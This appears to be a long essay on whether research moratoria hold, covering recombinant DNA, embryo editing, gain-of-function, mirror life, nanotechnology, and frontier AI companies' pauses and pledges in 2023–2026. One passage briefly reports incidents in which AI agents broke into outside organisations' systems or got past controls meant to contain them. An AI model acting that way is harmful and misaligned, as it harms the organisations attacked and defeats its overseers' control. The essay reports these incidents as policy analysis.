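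Those rules came under more strain than the moratorium had, because by then there was money to be made. In 1977 *Science* revealed that a team in San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, had used a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the results. The following year a Harvard group had to take its human insulin experiment to a high-security laboratory in England, where it failed. Its competitor Genentech, a new company, built the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells. This put Genentech's work under much lighter rules, and it won the race. Genentech broke no rule, but its success shows how a restriction can give an advantage to whoever finds a way around it.

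In a 1977 television interview, quoted by the magazine Distillations, Berg said that the moratorium had been right "in that time and place" but that he could not say what he would choose if he had to decide again.

### Edited children

Germline editing, which McKibben wanted to rule out, became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. Chinese researchers reported the first edits to human embryos in April 2015, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. They allowed laboratory research to continue, set no date for a review, and had no power to punish anyone.

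He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead. At the second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, he claimed to have edited the genomes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV, as Foong (2025) recounts in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*. A third edited child was born the next year. He expected admiration, but scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and no journal published his account of the twins. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison, finding that he had forged ethics documents and acted for fame and profit.

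He Jiankui was easy to catch because he wanted people to know. He had entered his trial in a public register, where a journalist found it days before the summit. But several American scientists had known of his plans for months, and although some advised him against them, none spoke out publicly. A clinic that wanted only a paying customer would have no reason to register its work, and an edited child looks like any other. Probably hundreds of clinics, at least, could attempt it, since it takes little more than a good fertility laboratory and a molecular biologist.

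The births did not start a race. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian geneticist, announced in 2019 that he meant to edit embryos too, but the Russian health ministry called this premature and he has reported no pregnancy. China imprisoned the scientist responsible for the births and in 2021 made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, although many Western commentators had expected it to exploit other countries' scruples. The moratorium has so far held despite his defection. The births are a serious matter for the three children and their families, but they don't create the genetic upper class that McKibben feared.

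Commercial interest now puts more pressure on the moratorium than He Jiankui did. By late 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, were openly working towards heritable editing to prevent disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million. The first company to offer a safe procedure could expect a large market, whereas He could expect only fame. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* describes heritable editing as banned in the United States, across Europe and in much of the world, which leaves some countries where a company could try it. The American ban rests on a budget clause, which Congress has to renew every year, that stops the drug regulator from considering applications.

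In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) and two allied organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on editing the human germline. ISCT (2025) argued that nobody had shown the procedure was safe, that few patients needed it as other treatments improved, and that there was no global agreement on its ethics. The call has no legal force, as BioNews noted in *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*, but its sponsors hoped to guide national legislatures. The sponsors also have an interest in restraint. According to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), they represent the researchers and companies closest to cell and gene therapy, most of whom treat existing patients and would suffer from a scandal over babies harmed by editing.

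That November the three organisations repeated their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), in reply to commercial claims that the technology was ready. Evidence since then favours them. In June 2026 *Chemical & Engineering News* reported that base editing, a newer and gentler method, had fixed some mutations in human embryos but created others. In August *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) asked for a wait of at least ten more years. If supporters begin the ten years again every year, the pause will gradually become a halt, and investors may lose patience.

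### Making pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know which mutations to look for in nature. Critics feared that the virus would escape or that someone would copy it. Experiments like these, which give a pathogen new abilities, are called gain-of-function research.

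In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause, which they kept to for a year while governments reviewed their rules. The signatories ran most of the laboratories able to do this work, so few rivals could have overtaken them. A virologist who broke the pause could have gained a paper and perhaps a grant, but would have had no product to sell.

The American government imposed a longer pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious, and asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. The NIH told 21 projects to stop and later let 10 of them resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when a review system replaced it, and by 2019 reviewers had approved further bird flu experiments by Fouchier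 and Kawaoka.

Opponents of the pause had warned that the work would move abroad, but nobody seems to have counted how much did. Some of it could not easily move, because it needed expensive high-containment laboratories and because American money paid for much of the foreign work, including Fouchier's. The best-known dispute concerns work that was already abroad. In 2016 the NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a New York charity that passed American grants to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whether its plan to combine parts of bat coronaviruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and the NIH agreed on condition that the work stop if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report a worrying result promptly, which EcoHealth denied.

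The funder could see the proposal and still had trouble deciding whether it was forbidden, as Joy's rule of thumb would predict. A laboratory that paid for its own experiments would not have had to ask a funder.

The current American rules are stricter. A policy released in July 2026 ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's and the re-creation of the 1918 flu virus. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. The policy also prohibits some American-funded projects abroad and permits others only after the funder has assessed both the threat and the institution's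 ability to oversee the work (ASPR, *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy*, 2026).

The ban on federal funding does not cover privately funded American laboratories or foreign laboratories with foreign money. Only a new statute could stop the privately funded American work, as the research-training provider CITI Program explains. The administration has asked other countries to adopt similar restrictions, MyChesCo reported in *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*, but its own ban is unilateral and does not depend on their answer. Agencies had 120 days to work out the details, so it is too early to tell whether research will move elsewhere.

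Critics of the policy worry less about a foreign rival than about natural outbreaks. The infectious disease experts in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) worry that the country will be less prepared for the next one. If they are right, a country that stops the research will be less prepared even if every other country stops too.

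### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. In principle it would work exactly like its natural counterpart, but other organisms' defences recognise molecules by shape and might fail to detect it.

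In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should build a mirror cell. They feared that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in many species, including humans, and spread unchecked because viruses and amoebae could not prey on them. Several of the scientists were giving up their own ambitions to build one. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had taken early steps towards a mirror cell before conversations with biosecurity experts alarmed her, according to a USA Today report quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. Public funders had supported the idea too. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) lists a $4 million American grant of 2019 to design and build mirror cells, and related projects funded by China's main science foundation and the European Commission.

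No group can yet build a mirror cell. Hunt (2024) reported for CNN in *Scientists warn of ‘unprecedented’ risks of research into mirror life* that doing so within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, still puts it ten to 30 years away. But biologists are making progress on the parts. In 2026 researchers at Adamala's university announced SpudCell, a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness assembled from non-living chemicals. It can copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. In theory, a method that builds a natural cell from scratch should also build a mirror cell from mirror-image ingredients.

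Whoever built the first mirror cell would gain very little. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) gives two motives for trying, scientific curiosity and the usefulness of mirror molecules, which make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But chemists can already make many such molecules without a living mirror cell. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this with the early nuclear age, when a bomb promised strategic advantage and some people hoped to use nuclear explosives for digging.

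An informal moratorium on creating mirror life appears to be holding. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and in March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. Under the American policy of July 2026, creating mirror organisms counts as dangerous gain-of-function research.

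*Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by organisers of a conference in Singapore in late September 2026, lists the gaps in current restrictions. No binding global prohibition exists, many of the limits don't apply to private funding, and scientists disagree on how far short of a living mirror bacterium research should stop. The mirror ribosome is the hardest case. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, so a mirror version would make mirror drugs much easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert in London, said he would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell.

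A defector might be hard to notice before it was too late. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, found few reliable early warning signs and thought that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded. They still advised the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are developing it.

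This advice applies even if a rival carries on, which makes sense if the danger is as great as they believe. A second mirror organism would not protect anyone from the first. In the worked example on racing and pausing, this corresponds to a prize so small and a catastrophe so large that pausing is the best reply even to a rival that races. Kalra and her colleagues also thought that secrecy would breed suspicion, as when Soviet scientists suspected that America's biological weapons programme had continued, so they wanted the United States to work openly with China from the start.

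Not everybody would reason this way. A government might disbelieve the warnings or think it could control the organism as a weapon. John Glass, one of the 38, told *Noema* he could imagine a drug company promising to keep its mirror life safely contained. The same article, *The Doomsday Organism*, quotes the geneticist George Church, who thought a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already begin from published work. A letter in *Issues in Science and Technology*'s *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* adds that stopping points researchers agree on among themselves will not restrain someone who wants to cause a catastrophe.

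Scientists disagree about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be, and nobody can settle the question completely without building them. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, told Scientific American in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would struggle to survive because they would compete so badly with natural ones, and he saw little sense in raising the alarm so early. Fady's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but he is less sure that the bacteria could evade the immune system and wants experiments on isolated mirror molecules to find out.

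### Why these moratoria held

The number of groups able to do the work greatly affected whether a moratorium would hold. If each of 20 laboratories has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a moratorium, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one will. With 500 laboratories, the chance is more than 99 per cent. Nearly all the leaders of recombinant DNA research could fit into one conference hall, and the bird flu researchers' signatures could fit on one page, but no comparable meeting could include every fertility clinic.

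The first to defect also stood to gain little. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended a year before Genentech existed, and the quarrels over insulin suggest it would have been harder to keep in 1978. He Jiankui broke a moratorium when he stood to gain only fame, so some people will defect even for a small reward. But the companies now interested in embryo editing hope to sell it to customers, and they have attracted more money than he ever did.

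Most of these scientists also depended on the same few funders and journals. A grant agency can see what a laboratory plans to do, and a journal can refuse to print the result, so neither needs an inspector to impose a penalty. Private money weakens the funders' hold. Secrecy weakens the journals', since a company that sells a product doesn't need to publish. (Companies that build advanced AI have private money, keep much of their work secret and expect large rewards for being first.)

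Finally, the moratoria that held best restricted little. Berg and his colleagues stopped two types of experiment for seven months, and the flu researchers first asked for 60 days. The mirror-life scientists want a much longer, perhaps permanent, restraint, but only on a single goal that almost nobody still has. Joy sometimes seemed to want researchers to give up whole fields, but none of these groups did so.

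These explanations fit the cases, but four cases are too few to show which mattered most. The conditions they describe also tend to occur together, because a new technique usually has few practitioners, has little commercial value and depends heavily on public grants. This suggests a moratorium is easiest to arrange early, when the evidence of danger is also weakest.

### The assemblers that nobody built

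Joy asked for restraint in nanotechnology at a similarly early stage. He took his fears from Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", machines smaller than a living cell that would build objects by placing reactive molecules exactly where needed. A single assembler would be nearly useless because it would work so slowly. Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist at Rice University, calculated that a machine adding a billion atoms a second would take about 19 million years to make an ounce of material. Drexler proposed that assemblers could first build copies of themselves. If each needed 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one would become 68 billion in ten hours. If the copying never stopped, the result would be the gray goo that Joy feared.

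Smalley thought such machines were impossible. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to hold all the atoms around the one it was placing, and that its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky to let go of an atom. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules precisely without them. His machine would hold a reactive molecule on the tip of an arm and press it against the spot where it was meant to react.

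In a published exchange of letters with Drexler in 2003, Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but said that enzymes work in water and can't make things like steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would work dry and rely on mechanical positioning. They disagreed about whether putting two molecules in the right place is enough to make the desired reaction happen reliably for a wide range of materials, and neither had an experiment that could settle it. A committee of the American National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet predict what such systems would achieve, and recommended experiments.

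President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, three months before Joy's essay appeared, and the American government has since spent more than $40 billion through it. Most of this paid for new materials, electronics, sensors and drug delivery rather than the kind of nanotechnology Drexler had proposed. The leaders of the field had good reason to keep their distance from him, because they were asking for public money and did not want the public to associate nanotechnology with gray goo. In the 2003 exchange, Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children.

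The only prominent call for a moratorium came from the ETC Group, a campaign organisation based in Canada. In *The Big Down* (2003) it asked governments to halt the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The group worried about self-replicating machines, but it was more immediately concerned that companies were putting nanoparticles into products such as sunscreen without knowing much about whether they were toxic. No government agreed to the moratorium. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended testing and regulating nanoparticles instead, and judged self-replicating machines too remote to need rules.

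There was no general relinquishment, and no one has built an assembler. Chemists have built molecular motors, work that won a Nobel prize in 2016, and a molecular arm that can make any one of four products. None of these devices can copy itself. Zyvex, a Texan company that James Von Ehr founded in 1997 to build an assembler, ended up selling instruments and materials.

This history shows that premise 1 of the objection, that a capable rival will pursue any technology that is feasible and advantageous, is little help in predicting which technologies rivals will pursue. Kurzweil and More had expected others to carry on if the responsible stopped. But when American funders turned away from assemblers, no other government is known to have started a large programme to build them, although Drexler's books were widely available and the reward would be enormous if he was right. This does not refute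 the premise, because assemblers may not be feasible. States and firms compete over technologies that they believe in and can develop in profitable steps. Assemblers rested on a doubtful theory and offered a distant reward, with no useful product along the way. A convincing demonstration could change that quickly, so a race could still begin.

Joy's forecast has held up poorly so far, though he was mostly looking ahead to 2030. The sacrifice involved in acting on it would have depended on the kind of restraint. A broad ban on nanotechnology would have covered much useful research, possibly including the fatty nanoparticles that carry the active ingredient in some COVID-19 vaccines. The narrow rule that Kurzweil endorsed, against devices that can replicate in a natural environment, would have sacrificed almost nothing, because nobody could build one. With a narrow ban, people give up little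 to guard against a danger that may never arrive, at least if they can tell what the ban covers.

The same reasoning applies to mirror life, and the forecast behind it has stronger evidence. Nobody has seen a dry assembler work, whereas every natural bacterium is evidence that its mirror image could live, even if it might not thrive. Ellington may still be right about the danger. If so, a ban on building mirror bacteria will have deprived the world of a scientific curiosity, but a ban on mirror chemistry would have deprived it of useful drugs.

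## AI companies that held back, and what their competitors did

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, lack most of the conditions that sustained the biologists' moratoria. Several have still held back, mostly in 2026, and their competitors' actions in the same weeks are directly relevant to the objection that rivals would carry on.

### The six-month pause that nobody took

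In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest language model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and it called on governments to impose one if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

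No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during the six months, so anyone watching only releases might have thought the laboratories were complying.

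The letter was a call for mutual restraint, but no company stopped, so it provides no evidence of how rivals would have treated a company that stopped first.

Some people in the industry rejected a pause for a reason unrelated to rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so the laboratories would not have known what to do with the time. He compared studying the dangers of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

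### Anthropic's pledge and the condition added to it

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the required safeguards were ready. Except in extreme emergencies, the original promise applied regardless of what competitors did, making it a rare case of a company committing in advance to unilateral restraint.

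Other companies wrote similar policies, but the promises soon became conditional. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In version 3.0 of its policy, in force from 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now hold back a dangerous model only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

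Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Max More had made much the same argument about relinquishment in 2000.

Under the new condition, the company promises to stop if it is far enough ahead of its rivals. This gives them no reason to stop, whereas a promise to stop if they did would give them one. The promise also no longer applies when the race is closest, which is when Armstrong's model of racing teams predicts that the leader will take the fewest precautions.

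### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's longest delay began that same month. It held back Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from February until June, when it released a model of the same class to the public. Meta released a new flagship model, Muse Spark, in April. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a software engineer, quotes Amodei's later claim that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". No other company has said how much of its lead it lost by delaying, and only Anthropic has the data to check this estimate.

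The pauses in the summer and autumn came after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems or got past controls meant to contain them. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. This kind of training rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

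Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood of mid-August to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Companies still released some kinds of model during the lull. Meta released Muse Glimmer, whose weights anyone can download, on 10 August. xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental model on 21 August. OpenAI itself began rolling out its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

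OpenAI went further later in September, when it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The company said this came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* gives a partial measure of the work OpenAI gave up for security. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it had stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during one security sprint so that the engineers could help.

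KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 28 September OpenAI also halted the planned October rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. Inc. Russia, citing Axios, says that on 18 November OpenAI described the delay and its temporary halts in training, and said it had needed more time to bring the model up to its internal standards.

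Competitors released strong models throughout this period. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, initially with restricted access, two days after OpenAI stopped the rollout. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog post hostile to Amodei, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and dates Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to 4 November. The companies that paused also released models. Anthropic and OpenAI each released one on 22 September, within minutes of each other according to the same post, and Anthropic released two more on 9 November.

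| When | Who held back | What stopped | For how long | What others did in the same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Nobody | Nothing | The letter asked for six months | Google trained Gemini |
| February–June 2026 | Anthropic | Public release of Mythos | About four months | Meta released Muse Spark |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Meta, xAI and DeepSeek released models |
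| August 2026 | Anthropic | Riskier training environments, outside hacking tests | Several weeks | As above |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No end date given | Anthropic and Google released or announced models |
| From 28 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Past its planned October release | Google and Moonshot released models |
| From November 2026 | Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Google released Gemini 4 Neon |

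In the last column, at least one competitor always carried on. That appears to confirm premise 1, but the column doesn't show how competitors responded to a pause or what they would have done without it. A company spends months preparing a large model, so Google had probably committed to Gemini 4 long before OpenAI stopped anything. Companies rarely announce their training decisions, which would reveal more than release dates do. OpenAI disclosed its two-week August pause only after it had begun, and rivals couldn't respond before they knew about it.

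Any slowdown by a competitor would be just as hard to interpret, because all the developers knew about the same incidents and several had suffered their own. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta may have been following OpenAI's example, or it may have been worried by its own tests. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing what Meta would have done if OpenAI had kept training.

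### Amodei's September essay

Constantin reports that, as of July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for slower AI development. The letter did not itself stop any work, and signing it carried little risk for an employee unless a manager objected. But executives could see from it that some staff they could not easily replace would support a slowdown.

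Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September. He used "pacing" to mean building AI slowly enough to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, rather than halting training. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit a team of outside evaluators with access like that of employees. The evaluators would report incidents and check that the company kept its safety commitments, much as supervisors work inside some banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, which he expected to be harder.

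Anthropic committed to the first step of its CEO's three-step plan, admitting evaluators, without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied within hours that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and that OpenAI would admit the same kind of evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is the clearest case in the record of one company matching another's unilateral commitment.

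The other replies promised less. Musk endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing", as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports. Zuckerberg declined. He thought companies should police themselves and didn't need anyone's permission or a cartel to do it.

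On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord brought Meta into a shared commitment, but nobody could enforce it. No company publicly committed to a specific limit on its rate of progress, which was the core of the second step.

### The antitrust obstacle

Amodei warned that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In the United States the main difficulty is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down on its own, but if the largest sellers of AI agree to delay their next products, their customers get less choice and worse products, and the agreement looks like a cartel's.

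A concern for safety may not be much of a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the Court held that a defendant cannot justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An AI company that defended a joint pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

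Conditional offers can also be risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against a company that had proposed a price truce to its rival during a call with investors, although the rival had not accepted. A court might treat slowing research more leniently than fixing prices, but a careful lawyer would still hesitate before letting a chief executive announce that the company will delay its next model if two named competitors do the same. The law thus discourages conditional offers, though game theory suggests they are the safest kind of restraint for a company to offer.

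Competitors have more freedom to set technical standards, share safety research or lobby together for a law that binds them all. The Department of Justice can also tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. By November, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) had offered the laboratories legal advice in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

Altman said in September that OpenAI could begin to earn the public's confidence without an antitrust exemption or a new law. His examples were steps that OpenAI can take alone. It can invite auditors, and it now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run will be safe, before each large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman also said that pacing meant accepting slower progress than was possible, but he did not explain how companies could agree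 on how much slower to go.

### The November proposals

A statute avoids this problem because companies can obey it without making an agreement with each other. Amodei (2026) outlined such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. It would require risk assessments before a company trained a new frontier model or used one internally, and mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, with power to block a model. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The law would also block the training or use of models that crossed set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. States could set stricter rules, and compliance would not shield a company from lawsuits.

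The most novel part concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop the next one. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

Anthropic adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. The company called this an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and said it would extend the delay if its safety work fell short. It paused general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had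 already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, was moving more than 100 additional employees, and had fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

The mathematician Olle Häggström harshly criticized the two-week wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier accused Amodei of proposing the equivalent of slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He now thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models remained before the critical point. Waits of 14 days would then add at most 12 weeks in total, while the 60 to 90 days proposed for the law would add 12 to 18 months. Only the law would come near the extra year or two that Amodei had said would greatly reduce the risk,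 and only if older models were much less useful for research during each wait.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The estimate came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which had studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. A company working at double speed that stopped completely for six weeks of the year would still advance 77 per cent further than it did the year before. Anthropic delayed only one stage of training one model, so the delay probably slowed it less than a complete stop would have.

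On the same day, OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence and prove their safeguards work before crossing each one. It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. According to the article, the main difference from Amodei's plan is that OpenAI would rely on an agreement among companies rather than on the law.

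The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants shared standards because it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold themselves to comparable standards. A player in an assurance game, who would hold back if confident that others would too, would describe its position this way, but the complaint would also be convenient for a company that meant to carry on regardless.

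Others responded with statements. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, reports that Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control of AI, and that Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, saw no way forward without regulation. None of the responses it describes included a matching delay or waiting period. Two days is too short for a competitor to rearrange its training schedule, but the September essay was by then eleven weeks old and had not led to a matching delay or waiting period either.

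### Two races

Amodei's strategy depends on a claim about how competition works, though he accepts that competition can lower safety standards. A company that skips a test can release its product sooner and win customers from a more careful rival, which then feels pressure to skip the test as well. Axios's sources inside the laboratories worried about this effect, and Inc. Russia reports that some of the researchers feared competition would influence decisions about what to release. Anthropic's revision of its policy in February is perhaps the best-documented example, since the company gave its rivals' conduct as the reason.

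Amodei contrasts this with a "race to the top", in which good practice spreads because it attracts people. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have the same effect. He thinks the race to the top works best if Anthropic is in the lead, but he insists that it does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

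Safety policies are Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's strongest example. In its statement on the February 2025 Paris AI summit, Anthropic described its 2023 policy as the first of its kind and welcomed commitments by more than 16 companies to follow safety plans. In June 2025, Amodei said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

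Recruits and customers may have had little to do with these commitments, however. Sixteen companies made them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, at the request of the British and South Korean governments. Amodei warned in 2025 that companies might lose their incentive to be open as their models became more powerful, and that a law might then be necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic later attached conditions to their promises, which suggests that he was right to worry and that companies can adopt a practice more readily than they accept the sacrifices it requires.

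Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, accepted that recruits can influence rivals but doubted how reliable their praise for Anthropic's values was as a signal. A candidate who wants a job there has a reason to praise those values, and a rival may then overestimate how much other candidates care about them. His larger objection was that when Anthropic races to build superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, it pushes its competitors to race too. If its safety standards are still inadequate, others may copy both the standards and the speed. Mowshowitz also saw less need for Anthropic to be first because, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence its rivals from second place.

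Mowshowitz also asked Amodei to separate his reasons for rejecting a pause by saying whether he would support an indefinite one that included everyone. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. That reason would disappear if every relevant developer stopped, but his other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and can be built safely, would remain. If he would oppose even a pause that included everyone, then rivals are not what keeps Anthropic from stopping.

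### Cheap commitments and costly ones

Many critics thought Anthropic was acting in its own interest. The September essay came out two months before the company's stock-market listing, and its sequel came out eleven days after the listing. The investor David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments more easily than small firms that adapt many models. Others suspected that the company had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as a virtue.

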